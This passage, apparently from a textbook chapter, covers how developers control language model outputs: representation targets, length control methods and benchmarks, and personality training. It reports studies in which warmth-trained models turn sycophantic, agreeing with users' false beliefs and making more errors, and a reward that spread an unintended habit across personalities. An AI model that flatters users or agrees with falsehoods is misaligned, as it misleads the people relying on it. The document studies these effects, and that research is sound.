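Distributional control works mathematically for any target, so someone has to choose one. For representation, one option is to match the real world. If 15% of a country's engineers are women, then 15% of the biographies should be about women, so that anyone who reads the whole collection gets an accurate picture. Raising the share from 10% to 15% needs a weight of only 1.6. Matching the real world can require changing the model, because training text doesn't reliably reflect real proportions and a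 model can exaggerate the imbalance in its data, as the one in the fantasy game did. The developer also has to decide which population to match, since the share of women differs between new graduates and retiring engineers, and between countries.

Aiming for equal shares requires no statistics about the real world. Khalifa and colleagues aimed for 50% women, and Dinan and colleagues write of their medieval fantasy world that "there is no obligation to recreate historical biases". This is convincing for fiction, which doesn't have to be factual, but equal shares would be a mistake in an account of who sat in eighteenth-century parliaments. The target also depends on which groups are counted. Two genders get half each, but equal shares for nationalities would give Iceland as many biographies as India.

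A developer can also choose not to set target shares. Huang and colleagues require only that the sentiment stay the same when the group changes, and they suggest that law or regulators might settle what counts as fair. This avoids a debate over percentages, but the model's output will still have some split, which was 90% men in the opening example. A model can avoid gendered words altogether in a short chat reply, but doing so is awkward in a biography.

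Equal or deliberately varied shares seem the better default for invented characters, while real-world shares seem better for texts that claim to describe an existing profession. A single model writes both kinds of text, so it needs to adapt the shares to the request instead of following one fixed target.

In the United States, the choice has become a political issue. Fortune (2025) describes a July 2025 executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as threats to reliable AI. On that view, training a model to write about male and female engineers equally often could count as introducing bias, while a supporter of equal shares would say that it removes some bias.

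Political views raise the same problem. Equal treatment is a natural target when reasonable people disagree about a question with two sides. Anthropic asks its models to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay factually accurate on every topic. Somebody then has to decide which questions are settled, and people who disagree with the consensus may see that decision as bias.

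Another approach is to ask users. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models to match. That would give developers a target without their first having to agree on a definition of bias. But perceived neutrality isn't the same as accuracy, and a model trained to raise it might learn to leave out facts that many users dislike.

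## Length and other properties that can be counted

These disputes don't arise with length. A program can count the words in a text instantly, and people agree on the count except in cases such as hyphenated words. But models that write good essays often miss a requested length, because length is much harder to control while writing than to check afterwards.

### Knowing when to stop

A model ends a text by drawing a special end token, which has some probability at every step. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of drawing it after each sentence. Its texts will average five sentences, but only 8% will have exactly five. To hit a length reliably, the end token has to be very unlikely until the text reaches that length and almost certain then, so its probability has to depend on how much the model has already written.

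Models are poor at counting the words they write. They generate text in tokens, but users ask for a number of words, and a rare word can take several tokens. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked models to add a word count to the end of their texts. When the limit was short, models typically wrote too much and reported too low a count. When it was long, they typically wrote too little and reported too high a count. GLM-4 9B reported the number in the request, however much it had written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that counting errors grow with the length of the text, and that Llama 3.1 8B, which counts words better than tokens, also keeps to word limits better than to token limits.

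One remedy is to put the count into the text so that the model doesn't have to keep track of it. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) does this with a prompt that instructs the model to print a countdown number before each word, showing how many words remain. A program can then delete the numbers. This requires no training, but the model has to generate a marker for every word.

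Even a model that counts words perfectly has to fit its content to the length limit from early in the text. If it has used 90 of its 100 words and is still on the second of three arguments, it has no good way to finish.

### At most, about and exactly 100 words

Suppose the lengths of a model's drafts follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 40. The table compares three requests when a program generates new drafts until one meets the request.

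| Request | Drafts that pass | Average number of drafts needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | 50% | 2 |
| About 100 words (90 to 110) | 21% | 5 |
| Exactly 100 words | 1% | 100 |

Truncation, or cutting a text off at the limit, needs only one draft. It always satisfies "at most 100 words", and the program can cut back to the last complete sentence, though the conclusion may be lost. For "about 100 words", the program can cut at the sentence end nearest to 100, which is never more than 10 words away if sentences are 20 words long. For "exactly 100 words", a cut after the hundredth word would then fall at the end of a sentence only about one time in twenty. Truncation also cannot lengthen a 70-word draft, which fails both the "about" and "exactly" requests.

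The damage from cutting off output at a fixed length depends on how far a model overshoots. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked models for short critiques of images and stopped them after 200 tokens, or about 175 to 190 words. Models that kept roughly to the requested range never reached the limit. Three wordier models had 21%, 38% and 92% of their critiques cut off mid-sentence.

Re-drawing avoids this because the model itself ended each accepted draft. It also takes few attempts when the length can be approximate. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), three small commercial models needed about two attempts per passage and missed the requested word count by 7% to 12% on average. Only 21% to 32% of the same passages matched the requested reading level. The text came out too easy at the two easiest levels and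 much too hard at the others. A program can score reading level too, but the score depends on word choice and sentence structure throughout the text, so stopping at the right moment doesn't help.

### Giving the model a length to aim for

In 2016, Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, compared training with decoding for models that turn the first sentence of a news story into a headline. They trained on about 3.6 million such pairs and gave the model the length of each headline as an extra input, much like a control code with a numerical value. They tried two versions:

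- LenEmb tells the model at every step how much space is left. If the target is 50 bytes (roughly 50 characters) and the model writes an 8-byte word, the next input is 42. The model learns a separate list of numbers for each remaining length.
- LenInit supplies the target only once, by setting the model's initial memory to m₀ = b · length, where b is a list of numbers learned in training. The model has to keep track of the remaining space by itself.

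The two decoding methods used an ordinary model. One, fixLen, blocked the end token until the text reached the target length and then forced it. The other, fixRng, let the model stop by itself but discarded candidate headlines whose length fell outside a permitted range. The table shows single-word overlap with human-written headlines, where higher is better. All four methods had a hard upper limit in this test.

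| Method | 30 bytes | 50 bytes | 75 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixLen (decoding) | 14.3 | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| fixRng (decoding) | 13.8 | 20.1 | 26.0 |
| LenEmb (training) | 14.2 | 20.8 | 26.7 |
| LenInit (training) | 14.3 | 20.9 | 25.9 |

Training gave slightly better headlines than decoding methods did at 50 bytes, and LenEmb did at 75. Training had no advantage at 30 bytes, probably because few training headlines were so short compared with their source sentences. The differences are small. In one example, a story about the skater Michelle Kwan withdrawing from the US championships, both decoding methods produced "kwan withdraws from us gp" at 30 bytes, which names the wrong event. LenInit produced "kwan quits us figure skating", where the shorter verb left room for the sport.

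*Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length* (2019) brought length inputs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by adding the target length to the signal that marks each token's position. Chat models usually get the target length as an ordinary sentence in the prompt instead, so they have to be trained to follow it.

Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, trained models to follow word limits using pairs of better and worse answers. They put a word limit before each request and worked out which answer should now be preferred. Suppose the better answer has 200 words and the worse one 120. The better answer is still preferred under a 210-word limit, but it is too long for a 150-word limit, so the 120-word answer is preferred instead. If the better answer is also the shorter one, it is preferred whether the limit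 allows both answers or only the shorter. From 3,200 pairs, they made 5,954 new ones and used DPO to train on the old and new pairs together.

Each limit in the test was the length of the shortest answer from three leading models of the time. Llama 2 70B exceeded 65.8% of these limits after ordinary DPO and 7.1% after training with limits. Its win rate against those shortest answers was 4.6% after ordinary DPO and 13.6% after training with limits, although part of that gain is automatic because an answer over the limit always lost. When the limits were cut to a tenth, the model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded almost all of them, while the model trained with limits still exceeded less than 10%. The training covered only "at most" requests with one fixed wording, so the results are weak evidence about exact lengths.

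### Rewarding a requested amount of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens, and the customer or developer pays for all of it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens. They added "Think for n tokens" to each maths problem, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

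r(y) = 1[y is correct] − α · |n − n_y|

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n_y is the number of tokens the model wrote, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while a wrong answer of the target length scores 0. A correct answer scores below 0 only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens, so correctness nearly always matters more than length.

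This reward also makes the model fill its allowance on easy problems. For users who only want a ceiling, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model further with a second reward:

r(y) = 1[y is correct] · clip(α · (n − n_y) + 0.5, 0, 1)

"Clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 when it uses exactly the token budget, 0.8 when it uses 1,000 fewer tokens and 0.2 when it uses 1,000 more. A wrong answer always gets 0, so the model can't increase its reward by giving up early.

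The version with exact targets was about one percentage point less accurate than the same model trained with the same 4,000-token maximum but no length control. The version with a ceiling was as accurate as the model without length control, and often used fewer tokens than the exact version, in some cases only half as many. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1, a decoding method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts "Wait" to prolong it. S1 often stops in the middle of an argument, whereas the trained model shortens its argument to fit the limit.

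Shorter reasoning leaves less room for checking. On one problem, the model with 512 tokens incorrectly added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, and gave the wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum of 291,600 and the right answer. Words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often in long outputs as in short ones.

Aggarwal and Welleck describe the length control as precise, with a mean error of about 3% on maths. But their formula averages the lengths before comparing them with the target, so an answer that is 20% too long cancels one that is 20% too short. The root-mean-square error, in which these errors don't cancel, was 18%, and another 500 training steps reduced it to 10%. On subjects outside the training data, the mean error was 20% to 40%, mostly because the model wrote less than requested when long reasoning was of little use.

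The Korean company Naver used both of L1's rewards to train its reasoning model, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). It trained the model for about 300 steps with exact targets and 100 with ceilings, choosing from five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. *LARFT* (2026) applies a similar reward to the number of words in an answer, max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c), where L is the actual word count and c the requested one. An answer of 90 words earns 0.9 if 100 were requested, as does an answer of 900 words if 1,000 were requested. L1's penalty, by contrast, is the same for a miss of 100 tokens whether the target is 200 or 4,000. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes LEASH, which raises the penalty when answers exceed the target and lowers it when they are shorter, so developers don't have to find the right strength in advance.

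### Why preference training makes answers longer

Training can also change length unintentionally. Yuan and colleagues started from 3,200 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. In 223 pairs, the answers differed by fewer than 10 words. In the rest, the raters preferred the longer answer 64% of the time (1,894 pairs to 1,083).

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a reward model scores an answer 0.1 points too high for every extra 100 words, and β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, is also 0.1. The formula for the optimal model then multiplies an answer's probability by 2.7 for every extra 100 words. If the base model's answers average 200 words, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 100, the optimal model's answers average 300.

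DPO has another weakness, because its implied reward is a sum over tokens. Making every token 1% more likely raises the log probability of a 100-token answer by about 1 and that of a 300-token answer by about 3. Training can therefore widen the gap between a long preferred answer and a short rejected one through tiny changes to many tokens, without the model learning much about why people preferred the longer answer.

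Longer answers are sometimes better, though. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had models write military planning briefs and graded them against lists of points that experts wanted to see. Without a word limit, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.70. With a limit of 3,000 words, it was only 0.26, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. A longer brief is more likely to include the required points, and a reader who needs them is right to prefer it. The bias is a problem when raters reward length that adds nothing, or when they miss errors in the extra text.

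Researchers have proposed corrections at several stages:

- Length-regularised DPO adds a term for length to the training objective, so that the model gains less by making its answers longer.
- SimPO replaces the sum over tokens with an average per token, as *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) explains in its list of such methods.
- SamPO samples tokens so that the longer answer doesn't contribute more of them, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).
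- Length-controlled scoring leaves training alone and corrects the test. It estimates statistically how much length affects the judge's preferences and removes that part.

Yuan and colleagues tested two of these, length-regularised DPO and length-controlled scoring. Length-regularised DPO at its stronger setting cut the average answer of Llama 2 70B from 211 words to 187, but the model still broke 45% of the stated limits. Length-controlled scoring could be manipulated, since one model's score varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the length they told it to write. They argue that no single length is right for every request, so the user should state one. This is convincing, but most users never give a word limit, and without one their own 70B model averaged 220 words, slightly more than after ordinary DPO.

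Their results also show that preference training doesn't always lengthen answers. The Llama 2 chat model's answers averaged 296 words before DPO on these pairs and 218 afterwards. The raters tended to prefer longer answers, but people wrote the answers in the collection, and these were probably shorter than the chat model's usual answers.

### How well models keep to a length

*LIFEBench* is the broadest test so far. Zhang and colleagues gave 26 models 10,800 requests in English and Chinese, with lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). For "equal to" requests, the score falls with the relative error d:

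score = 100 · e^(5d) if the text is too short, and 100 · e^(−2d) if it is too long

A text that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82, on the reasoning that a user can delete extra text more easily than write what is missing. The table shows average scores for some of the models.

| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
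| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

The "at most" scores are high partly because a limit of 8,192 words is easy to stay under. On "equal to" requests of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40. Some models stopped early or refused, and at 8,192 words, early stops and refusals made up more than 10% of answers on average. Reasoning helped with short texts, because a model could draft an answer, count its words and revise it before replying.

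These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones still rarely hit an exact length at the first attempt, but the best can correct themselves almost perfectly if a program does the counting. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for texts with an exact word count between 10 and 500 that also contained three to five required words or phrases. After each failure, a program gave the model its current count, the number of words to add or delete, and any required words that were missing. Models could revise up to eight times. A second set of tasks required particular words in particular places, and a third required a certain number of sentences while also forbidding some words or limiting sentence length.

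| Model | Exact length, first draft | After revision | Word placement, first draft | After revision | Sentence rules, first draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 52.9% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 51.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 33.3% | 50.8% | 71.3% | 97.3% |
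| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% | 75.0% | 97.9% |

Counting a few sentences is evidently much easier than counting a few hundred words. Revising a draft is also a far more efficient way to reach an exact length than generating new drafts. GPT-5.6 Sol has a 5.2% chance of success per draft, so nine independent drafts would give it at most a 38% chance, compared with 99.6% for one draft and eight revisions.

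Smaller models often couldn't use the feedback. One version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged when told to add up to 20 words or remove up to 10. In 85% of the failed attempts at exact length, the model repeated an earlier draft word for word at least once. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B did much better than a Qwen model four times as large. It also far outperformed the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 when both started from the same drafts.

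Upper limits are easier to meet, but current models still often reach them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues told every model about their 3,000-word limit and enforced it before grading, yet many briefs reached it. Models can also treat a limit as a target. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models about contested political questions, and all eight wrote more when told to stay within 1,000 words than when given no limit. With shorter limits, the models included a smaller share of the main arguments on each topic.

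#### Effort and verbosity settings

Some products let users adjust length without specifying a number. A reasoning-effort setting affects how much the model reasons before it answers, while a verbosity setting affects how long and detailed the visible answer is. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists configurable reasoning effort among the features of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Levels such as low, medium and high work like control codes, producing more or less reasoning without setting the number of tokens. A developer who has to stay within a fixed number of tokens needs either a model trained on numerical targets, as L1 and Naver's model were, or a hard limit that may cut the reasoning short.

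A task may need different settings for reasoning length and answer length. A difficult yes-or-no question may need thousands of tokens of reasoning but only a one-word answer, while a long product description may need almost no reasoning.

### Rules that a program can enforce

If a program can tell at each step which tokens would break a rule, it can set their probabilities to zero. To guarantee exactly 100 words, it does the following:

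1. It counts the words after every token.
2. Until the text has 100 words, it forbids the end token.
3. Once the hundredth word has begun, it forbids any token that would start another word, so the model can only complete that word, add punctuation and stop.

After each step, the program rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a token as usual. The same technique can exclude a banned word or force a list to have five items. It needs no training and only one draft, and it works even if the model counts badly. Like steering, it requires access to the token probabilities.

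The program can guarantee only the properties it counts. Suppose a text must be 100 words long and the first 99 end with "The delay was due to the". The program can make sure that exactly one more word follows, and "weather" fits, but the true cause may have been the late arrival of the steel. If the model has finished its answer after 70 words, forbidding the end token forces it to pad the text with 30 more. Requiring particular words causes similar problems. The system that included all four keywords every time wrote less fluently than a chat model.

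These problems arise because the program blocks only immediate violations, as in the earlier example of words limited to five characters, and doesn't make the model plan ahead. Steering can help the model do some of this planning. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a second model to predict how many tokens remain after each candidate token, then favours candidates whose prediction is closest to the remaining budget. This raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30.9 to 64.8 on a version of *LIFEBench* that counts tokens, and cut its average deviation from 71% to 44%. That deviation is still large, so a developer who needs an exact count would have to add a hard rule. The rule harms the text less if the model is already close to a natural ending when the rule takes effect. Kikuchi and colleagues combined learned length control with a hard limit for their main comparison. At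 75 bytes, LenEmb scored 26.7 with the hard limit and 26.4 without it, so enforcing the limit on a model that had learned to plan for it did not reduce measured quality.

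## Style, personality and their side effects

Developers often treat style like length, as something they can adjust without changing the content. OpenAI says ChatGPT's personalities work this way. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, it says the same of the newer tone settings, which users could combine with a base style. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists seven base styles: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Experiments with warmer models and a fault that OpenAI traced to the Nerdy style cast doubt on whether style and content are separate.

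### One answer in three versions

Suppose a user writes, "I keep my bread in the fridge so that it stays fresh. That works, right?" A plain answer is "No. Bread goes stale faster in the fridge, though it takes longer to go mouldy." A writer can change the manner of this answer at three levels:

- Style is the choice of words and sentence structure. A formal version would be "That is incorrect. Refrigeration accelerates staling, although it delays mould."
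- Tone is the attitude towards the reader or the subject. A warm version would be "So many people do that! It does keep mould away, but bread actually goes stale faster in the fridge."
- Personality is a recognisable pattern of style, tone and habits over many answers. A cynical version would be "No. It's going stale faster in there, but at least it won't be mouldy when you bin it." One such remark could be chance. It becomes a personality if the answers about tax and football have the same edge.

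All three versions contain both facts. But a model could also reply, "So many people do that, and it really does keep mould away!" Everything in this reply is true, and someone judging only warmth might like it best, but it would leave the user's mistaken belief uncorrected.

Some content stays the same when a model's personality changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, compares several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the question "Where can I buy steroids?" The original replied "I can't help with that." Versions fine-tuned to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic also refused, but the rest of their answers varied. The sarcastic version mentioned legal supplements, and the protective one suggested seeing a doctor.

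Conditioning a model on tone can also change the content of its replies. Suppose a model corrects a mistaken user 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time. If 10% of its corrections and 40% of its agreements are warm, then warm corrections and warm agreements each make up 8% of all replies. A model conditioned only on warmth would therefore agree with the mistaken user half the time.

### Five models trained to be warmer

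In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth training has these effects. They expected it would, because people often soften unwelcome facts to protect a relationship, and models learn from what people write.

For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, sampled evenly from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, coding and refusals. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer. The instructions, which appear in the preprint, asked for the voice of the user's closest friend, with empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we", but also told GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals to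 check that it had done so.

They fine-tuned five models on the new replies: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2 to compare how likely a text was after two kinds of opening:

warmth(x) = log P(x | "My friend said" and similar) − log P(x | "The stranger said" and similar)

Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the output warmer than that of the original models.

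The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and false claims such as conspiracy theories (Disinfo). Models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In one sample answer, the warm Mistral model apologised for an earlier mix-up, although there had been no earlier conversation. It then named John Swinney as the Scottish National Party leader who resigned in July 2000, but the correct answer was Alex Salmond.

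The researchers also added a personal remark or a false belief to each question, for example "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any remark about the relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
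| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. The increases for sadness and for false beliefs are large enough to matter, especially because people in distress are among those most likely to want a warm reply. One example in the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) is the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most language models identify it as false, but a warm model's reply began by calling coughing "an interesting response".

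The journal version reports the same main figures as the preprint (7.4, 11.9 and 11 points) but describes the effect of sadness more cautiously. The preprint compared the 11.9 points with a baseline of 6.8 and described the gap as nearly doubled, while the journal version uses the baseline of 7.4 and reports a 60% increase. Both abstracts mention increases of 10 to 30 points, and in a press release Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate". Those figures can only describe the worst cases, because the average increase on each of the four tests was below 10 points.

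#### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that the smallest model, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only standard tests would have missed most of the damage. The warm answers were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

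The most important check was to train models in the opposite direction, on cold versions of the replies that GPT-4o had written to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The resulting models had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the original models. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the friendliness from the warm ones. Any fact lost in the warm rewriting would then have been missing from the cold replies too, so faulty rewriting is unlikely to explain the warm models' extra errors. The preprint tested cold versions of only Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, which made significantly fewer errors than the warm versions in about 90% of the conditions. The journal version added GPT-4o, and the figure fell to 79%.

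The researchers also gave the original models the warmth instructions as a prompt instead of training them. Errors also rose, but by less than with training, and not for every model and test. The largest increases were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B when the user stated a false belief.

### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, arguing that fine-tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations harms a model whatever the tone, because long, casual chats differ from the short factual questions in the tests. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on them, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows average accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

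| Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Factual accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points without added warmth and by 5.9 points with it. For these models, the loss seems to come from the fine-tuning itself.

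The two experiments cover different models, so this doesn't refute the earlier study. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues made cold versions only of larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter model in Ibrahim's study, which had no cold version, was the one that lost general knowledge. Small models may suffer from any training of this kind, and larger ones mainly from training for warmth.

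The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, in which a model only picks an answer, so its tone has little chance to affect the result. Their test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, could hardly detect any harm from warmth because the three models already agreed with the user in about 95% of cases before training.

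One of their results supports the case against warmth. They also trained versions on "adaptive" replies, whose tone suited the subject, such as direct for maths and warm for emotional support. These did no better than the uniformly warm versions on the factual tests. But on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, the uniformly warm versions did worse than the adaptive ones in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. Warmth seems to do the most harm when the conversation pushes the model towards a false answer, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that the effects were larger when users stated false beliefs.

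Another objection is that the GPT-2 measure of warmth is a poor measure of empathy. When Shi and colleagues had people judge which of two replies was more empathetic, the measure matched their judgments only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge. But Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth more broadly, to include friendliness and trustworthiness, and their human raters confirmed the difference in warmth. The measure was also not used to count errors.

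#### Could better data avoid the trade-off?

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from sources that matched the skills in their tests. Even when every reply in it was warm, average accuracy on the three factual tests fell by no more than about a point, though training on similar questions must have helped limit the loss. Honesty, which MASK measures, was harder to preserve. With uniformly warm replies, MASK scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. With adaptive replies, they fell by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek but rose by 20 for Qwen. Adaptive training also reduced sycophancy in Llama, but only from 96% to 90%.

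Better data can therefore prevent most of the factual errors and some of the dishonesty, at least in small models. But the uniformly warm versions were still the most empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that disagree kindly, such as those of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Rewarding empathy without accuracy is unlikely to work. When Shi and colleagues tried it on one 7-billion-parameter model, empathy rose while factual recall and honesty fell.

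How much this matters in practice is uncertain. All five models in the warmth study date from 2024, and large companies may use better training methods than fine-tuning on rewritten chats. Real messages may also rarely combine a sad remark, a false belief and a factual question. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that companies building companion apps often use simple fine-tuning like the study's, and users of those apps are more likely to write such messages.

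### How a reward for nerdiness produced goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a side effect that was harmless and easy to count. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise.

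The investigation then went through three steps:

1. OpenAI looked at where the word appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common in that personality as elsewhere.
2. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.
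3. OpenAI tracked the words during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. As mentions increased with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, so some mention of goblins was to be expected under that personality. The reward applied only when those instructions were present, but the model had one set of weights for all personalities, and the habit spread to the others.

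Later training could strengthen the habit. A playful answer with a goblin in it earned a high reward, so the model wrote more such answers. Some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit from them. If each round made a tic 50% more common, it would go from one answer in 1,000 to about one in 130 after five rounds. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

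OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. Such a filter needs some care, since most mentions of frogs in the data turned out to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions. An instruction works at once and is easy to remove, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back. But the instruction leaves the tendency in the model, which may mention the creatures again wherever the instruction is missing.

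OpenAI could trace this habit because a program can count mentions of goblins. If the same reward had slightly favoured overconfident answers, the cause would have been much harder to find.

### Finding a trait inside the model

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a way to detect less obvious changes. Like toxicity, a trait such as sycophancy has its own rough direction in the activations, and Lambert's textbook explains how to find it. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. The model under study answers questions under both, and a program averages its activations over each set of answers. The persona vector is the difference:

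v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

A program can use v for activation steering, adding it to strengthen the trait or subtracting it to weaken it. The vector also has three uses connected with training and monitoring:

- A program can measure how far the activations point along v just before an answer begins, which predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait.
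- Before fine-tuning, it can flag training examples whose activations differ from the model's usual ones in the direction of v.
- During fine-tuning, it can add v to the activations and remove it afterwards. This is preventative steering.

Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training can keep its weights from learning that trait. Suppose the training data contains flattery, and imitating it requires a shift of 2 units along v. Without steering, training changes the weights to produce that shift, and the finished model flatters people. If steering adds the 2 units during training, the weights don't have to change in that direction, and the shift disappears when steering is turned off. If steering adds only 1 unit, the weights learn to produce the remaining unit.

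Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how well this works. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), which raised the trait score to between 89% and 100%. Then they repeated the training with preventative steering at increasing strengths. The table shows the trait score at the highest strength, and the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that succeeded without and with steering.

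| Trait and model | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
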